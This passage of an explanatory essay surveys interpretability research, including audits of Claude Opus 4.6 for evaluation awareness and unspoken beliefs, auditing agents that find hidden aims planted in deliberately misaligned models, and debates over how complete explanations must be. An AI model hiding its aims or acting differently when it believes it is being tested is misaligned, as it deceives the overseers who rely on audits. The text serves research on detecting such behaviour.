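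These are findings that something is present, so they do not depend on a high completeness score. The team also supported them with other methods. For evaluation awareness, it compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. Each time, the measure moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that this confirms a state that differs between tests and real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. It might instead track artificial wording or benchmark format.

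The audit covered 60 to 80% of the variance at one layer, so it could not support a claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had no other unspoken beliefs. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might clear a model because no worrying description turned up. They also point out that the tool is hardest to check where it is most needed, since nobody knows a production model's hidden aims in advance.

Deliberately misaligned models partly fill this gap, because the researchers know the right answer. In an earlier exercise, auditors had access to the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, and DeepMind's team said that some of the auditors' solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Auditing agents with the autoencoders could sometimes find the cause without the training data, which answers that criticism. It is still unclear whether a planted aim is as hard to find as one that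 arises on its own.

### How much explanation is enough

For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to explain a model completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On this view, the residual is unfinished work, and a completeness score measures how much is left. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that it may be possible to understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Sharkey and colleagues apply a similarly strict standard when they call error nodes an inadequate way to handle what a dictionary misses.

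DeepMind's team abandoned complete reverse engineering in 2025 and argued that making advanced AI go well doesn't require it. The team thinks a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It is willing to work with the legible part and ignore the rest or limit its effects. It now judges methods by tasks with checkable answers, on which SAEs have a mixed record. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs did help researchers discover things they were not looking for, including a hidden goal.

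Neel Nanda, who leads that team, doubts that the field can ever reach completeness. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes his view as that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexity to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. If he is right, no completeness score will ever establish that a model has no dangerous concept, and safety arguments will also need other kinds of evidence.

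Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that they had "shifted substantially" over the past year, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another is that AI systems have caused real incidents, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They need to identify which concepts were present on one occasion, so partial coverage is often enough.

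One commenter on DeepMind's essay criticised this retreat, arguing that the search for near-term usefulness steers researchers away from basic science, and that nobody could have justified the largest discoveries in basic science in advance by their applications. The team concedes that this may be true and wants some researchers to continue the ambitious programme.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, challenges the pessimists more directly. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that networks look tangled mainly for ordinary, fixable reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. In a version with a modified architecture but the same size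 and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

If the hypothesis holds, the reconstruction problem disappears, because a layer's neurons together reproduce its activation exactly. The remaining uncertainty is in the descriptions, where Paulo and Belrose found the larger weakness. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, that would add 0.07 nats, about as much as splicing in one of the better SAEs.

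testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but questions what it shows about safety. Researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal. A 2.9% rise in average loss leaves room for the one token in a million.
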